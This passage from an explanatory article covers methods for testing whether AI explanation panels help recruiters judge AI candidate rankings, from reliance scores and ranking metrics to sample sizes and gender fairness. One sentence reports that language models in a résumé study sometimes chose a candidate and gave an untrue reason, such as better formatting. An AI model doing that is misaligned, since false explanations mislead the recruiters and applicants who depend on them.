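| Rankings followed | 74 | 93 |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 54 to 94 | 73 to 87 |
| Score of someone who can't tell right from wrong rankings | 64.4 | 75.8 |
| Actual score | 74 | 79 |
| *Q* | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Recruiters with the ranking alone score 9.6 points more than someone who follows just as many rankings but chooses which ones at random. With the panel, this advantage shrinks to 3.2 points, partly because recruiters who override only seven rankings have little opportunity to show judgement. Recruiters with the panel gain 11.4 points by following the rankings more often and lose 6.4 from the smaller advantage, a net improvement of five points.

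Recruiters can also follow the AI too rarely. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, recruiters who follow fewer than 60 per cent of its rankings can't beat its accuracy, however well they choose which ones to override. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they have to follow more than 80 per cent to beat it.

Schoeffer and colleagues used this method to re-examine earlier experiments. In one, by Liu and colleagues, people followed 86 to 88 per cent of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67 per cent of the time. They overrode more right recommendations than wrong ones, and interactive explanations did not help. In another, people overrode the AI more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, and less often when it highlighted only words relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made them better at telling when the AI was wrong. A hiring panel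 that lists only job-related factors could likewise make recruiters follow the ranking more often.

Unlike *d′*, *Q* depends on the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues say it does not, but their formula includes that accuracy. If the AI in the example were right only 60 times in 100 and recruiters followed right and wrong rankings at the same rates as before, *Q* would rise from 0.63 to 0.67 with the panel, while their score fell from 68 to 63. *Q* is therefore safer for describing one test than for comparing panels on different systems.

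Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people can outperform an AI by luck. Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases, and someone follows it in 7 of the 10, picked at random. That person has an 18 per cent chance of beating the AI. In a short trial like this with 50 recruiters, about nine would appear to have improved on the system even if none of them could spot an error.

### Confidence and whole lists

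The team should compare each recruiter's confidence with how often she is right. Suppose the panel raises recruiters' average confidence from 75 to 90 per cent, while their accuracy rises from 74 to 79 per cent. Their overconfidence has then grown from 1 percentage point to 11. The gap is likely to be much larger for the wrongly ranked pairs, where only 3 of 20 choices are right. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks. The readers were language models, so this result is a reason to measure recruiters' confidence but doesn't show how it would change.

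For full lists, the team can ask recruiters to put all five candidates in order and compare the result with the right order. Kendall's tau counts the pairs in the same order in both lists (*C*) and the pairs in opposite orders (*D*), for *n* items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. But it treats a mistake at the bottom of the list as seriously as one at the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives more weight to the top. It adds up the value of each item, reduced according to its position, and divides the total by that of the ideal order:

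$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2^{rel_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal order}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance, or suitability, of the item in position *i*. Suppose the right order is Costa, Adams, Brandt, Dhillon, Evans, with suitability ratings of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Recruiter's order | Tau | nDCG | Right people interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
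| Adams, Brandt, Costa, Dhillon, Evans | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1 of 2 |
| Costa, Adams, Evans, Brandt, Dhillon | 0.6 | 0.99 | 2 of 2 |

Tau gives both orders the same score, although only the first leaves the best candidate without an interview. *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) describes a version of tau that takes the position of errors into account. If there are two interviews to give, the simplest useful measure may be how many of the right two people get one.

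Weak candidates can also inflate tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compared two ways of ranking 75 search systems and found a tau of 0.89, which fell to 0.84 without the 15 worst systems. If a team fills its lists with clearly unqualified applicants, tau will be high for every version of the screen.

If recruiters rank the list both before and after seeing the AI's ranking, the team can measure how far they move towards it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) used this method and found that people who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it. They had more room to move, so a fair comparison of panels has to allow for where each person started.

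### The most a panel could achieve

Before testing any panel, a team can estimate how much room there is for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each kind of evidence goes with each outcome, and always makes the best choice. They compare this reader's average score with the score of someone who knows only the overall odds and looks at nothing else:

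$$\Delta = R_{\text{all evidence}} - R_{\text{overall odds}}$$

This difference is the most that anyone could gain from using the evidence well, and it does not depend on the panel. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the output adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only because they don't make full use of the information they have. The proof would not cover panels that include outside facts, as LinkedIn's sometimes did.

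Suppose an ideal reader of the CVs in the example could choose correctly in 90 pairs out of 100. Recruiters with the ranking alone score 74, so no panel computed from those CVs could add more than 16 points. The recruiters could gain six of those points by always following the ranking, but the other ten would require good judgement. If the ideal reader could score only 81, the company might decide that a panel was not worth testing.

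Guo and colleagues also estimate how much useful information people's unaided decisions leave unused, and then compare both limits with the effect of the explanation in an experiment. They applied this to two earlier studies:

- **Fake hotel reviews:** people were poor at this task, so they had a lot to gain. Heat maps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps of random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Without the random version, the researchers could have credited the whole gain to the content of the explanations.
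- **Beer and book reviews:** the explanations contained little that people had not already used, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this before the experiment.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if readers can use them to verify the answer. A recruiter can't verify an answer from a statement that the system is unreliable for a certain kind of case, but the statement could lead her to rely more on her own knowledge.

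These limits depend on the quality of the data used to calculate them. Because every CV is different, a careless calculation would treat each one as perfectly predicting its own right answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on held-out data. People may also know things that aren't in the data, so the researchers suggest including decisions people make without AI in the evidence. The company would therefore benefit from running the group without AI first.

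### When recruiters disagree about who is best

All of these measures need a right answer, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about Adams and Costa. One solution is to build pairs of candidates whose order isn't in dispute. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took real job advertisements and had a language model write a résumé that met every requirement. They then removed one to three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred ones to create a stronger candidate, so the stronger candidate in each pair has every qualification the weaker one has, plus at least one more.

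They used these pairs to test nine language models, the newest from 2025. When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models chose the stronger one in 44 to 93 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and on which software had written the résumés. When the candidates differed by three, the range was 73 to 99 per cent. A team testing recruiters could also vary the number of qualifications by which candidates differ to make pairs easier or harder.

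This method can't show whether Costa's experience leading a team outweighs Adams's certificate, the kind of decision recruiters find difficult. The résumés may also be unusually clear. When Castleman and colleagues based the test on real résumés posted online, the models' accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points.

For more realistic pairs, the team could ask several experts to choose independently, without seeing the ranking, and keep the pairs on which they agree. These pairs will tend to be easier, and the experts may share prejudices. Reporting results separately for constructed and expert-judged pairs would show whether the conclusion depends on how the team decides which choice is correct.

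Later job performance seems a better standard, but a company sees it only for the people it hires. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem and offers a way to compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone despite the missing outcomes. The method is safest if the company chooses at random which cases come with a recommendation. It can also work on existing records, but only if no unrecorded factor affected both which cases got a recommendation and how they turned out. Having the same recruiters handle cases with and without recommendations creates the problem Raji and Liu describe, so the company should randomise by recruiter where it can.

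### How many people and how many pairs

Suppose recruiters without a panel follow half of the wrong rankings, and the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent among recruiters with one. If judgements were independent, the company would need about 385 judgements of wrong rankings per group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each recruiter judges eight wrong rankings and the correlation between her answers is 0.2, the company needs 2.4 times as many judgements, or about 115 recruiters per group. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about 470 recruiters per group.

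Published experiments planned for similar sample sizes. Cau and Spano calculated that they needed 187 to 286 people to detect medium-sized effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) ran a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate larger experiments and settled on 300. Few companies employ 460 recruiters, so many would have to hire outside participants or accept that they can detect only large effects. The group without AI is the easiest to shrink, because everyone who answers first also provides an unaided judgement.

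The number of pairs matters too, because eight wrong rankings shown to a thousand recruiters are still only eight examples of what the system gets wrong. Bogani and colleagues handled this with a statistical model that allows for differences among people and among items.

A harmful panel can still produce a result that isn't statistically significant. The company should therefore decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, and check whether the data rule out a larger one. Lukassen and colleagues treated differences of up to about five percentage points as trivial. In one comparison that found no significant effect, they put the probability that the true effect was that small at only 35 per cent.

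### Candidates who affect each other

Pairs make errors easy to count, but on a longer list, one candidate's panel can change how a recruiter treats another. A detailed panel for Adams may use up the time the recruiter would have spent on Costa, and once she has chosen two people to interview, she can't choose anyone else. The team should therefore treat each list of five candidates as one decision, not five separate observations, and record which CVs and panels the recruiter opened. If panels help with pairs but not with lists, these records may show that recruiters never reached the candidate they should have chosen.

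### Which errors disappear

An average can also hide unfairness. Suppose half of the 20 wrong rankings in the example put a man above a better-qualified woman, and the other half put a woman above a better-qualified man. Recruiters with the panel catch three errors, which could all be of the second kind. The team should therefore calculate *H* and *F* separately for rankings that put the man first and rankings that put the woman first, which takes a larger sample.

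A test can also use pairs of equally qualified candidates. Castleman and colleagues gave models reworded copies of the same résumé with different signs of race and gender. When the models had to choose, each group should have won about half the time, but several models chose white men less often. When the models could decline to choose, they sometimes chose anyway and gave an untrue reason, such as better formatting. A test of recruiters should also include a "too close to call" button, though they may not use it much once they see a ranking. In one experiment, people who were offered no bonus for accuracy said "I don't know" 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it.

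### After several weeks

A single session can't show how a panel will affect recruiters after months of use. They may stop reading it, learn which mistakes to expect or lose the habit of judging for themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts became less willing to accept an AI's advice as they continued to receive it. This decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice, though the evidence for that difference was borderline.

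A longer trial would measure *H* and *F* every week. Recruiters would also judge pairs without AI at the beginning and end, to show whether their own judgement has improved or declined. The trial would need a steady supply of planted errors, which must not cause real applicants to miss out on an interview. The company can therefore use invented candidates or vacancies it has already filled, and tell recruiters at the start that some of the lists will be tests.
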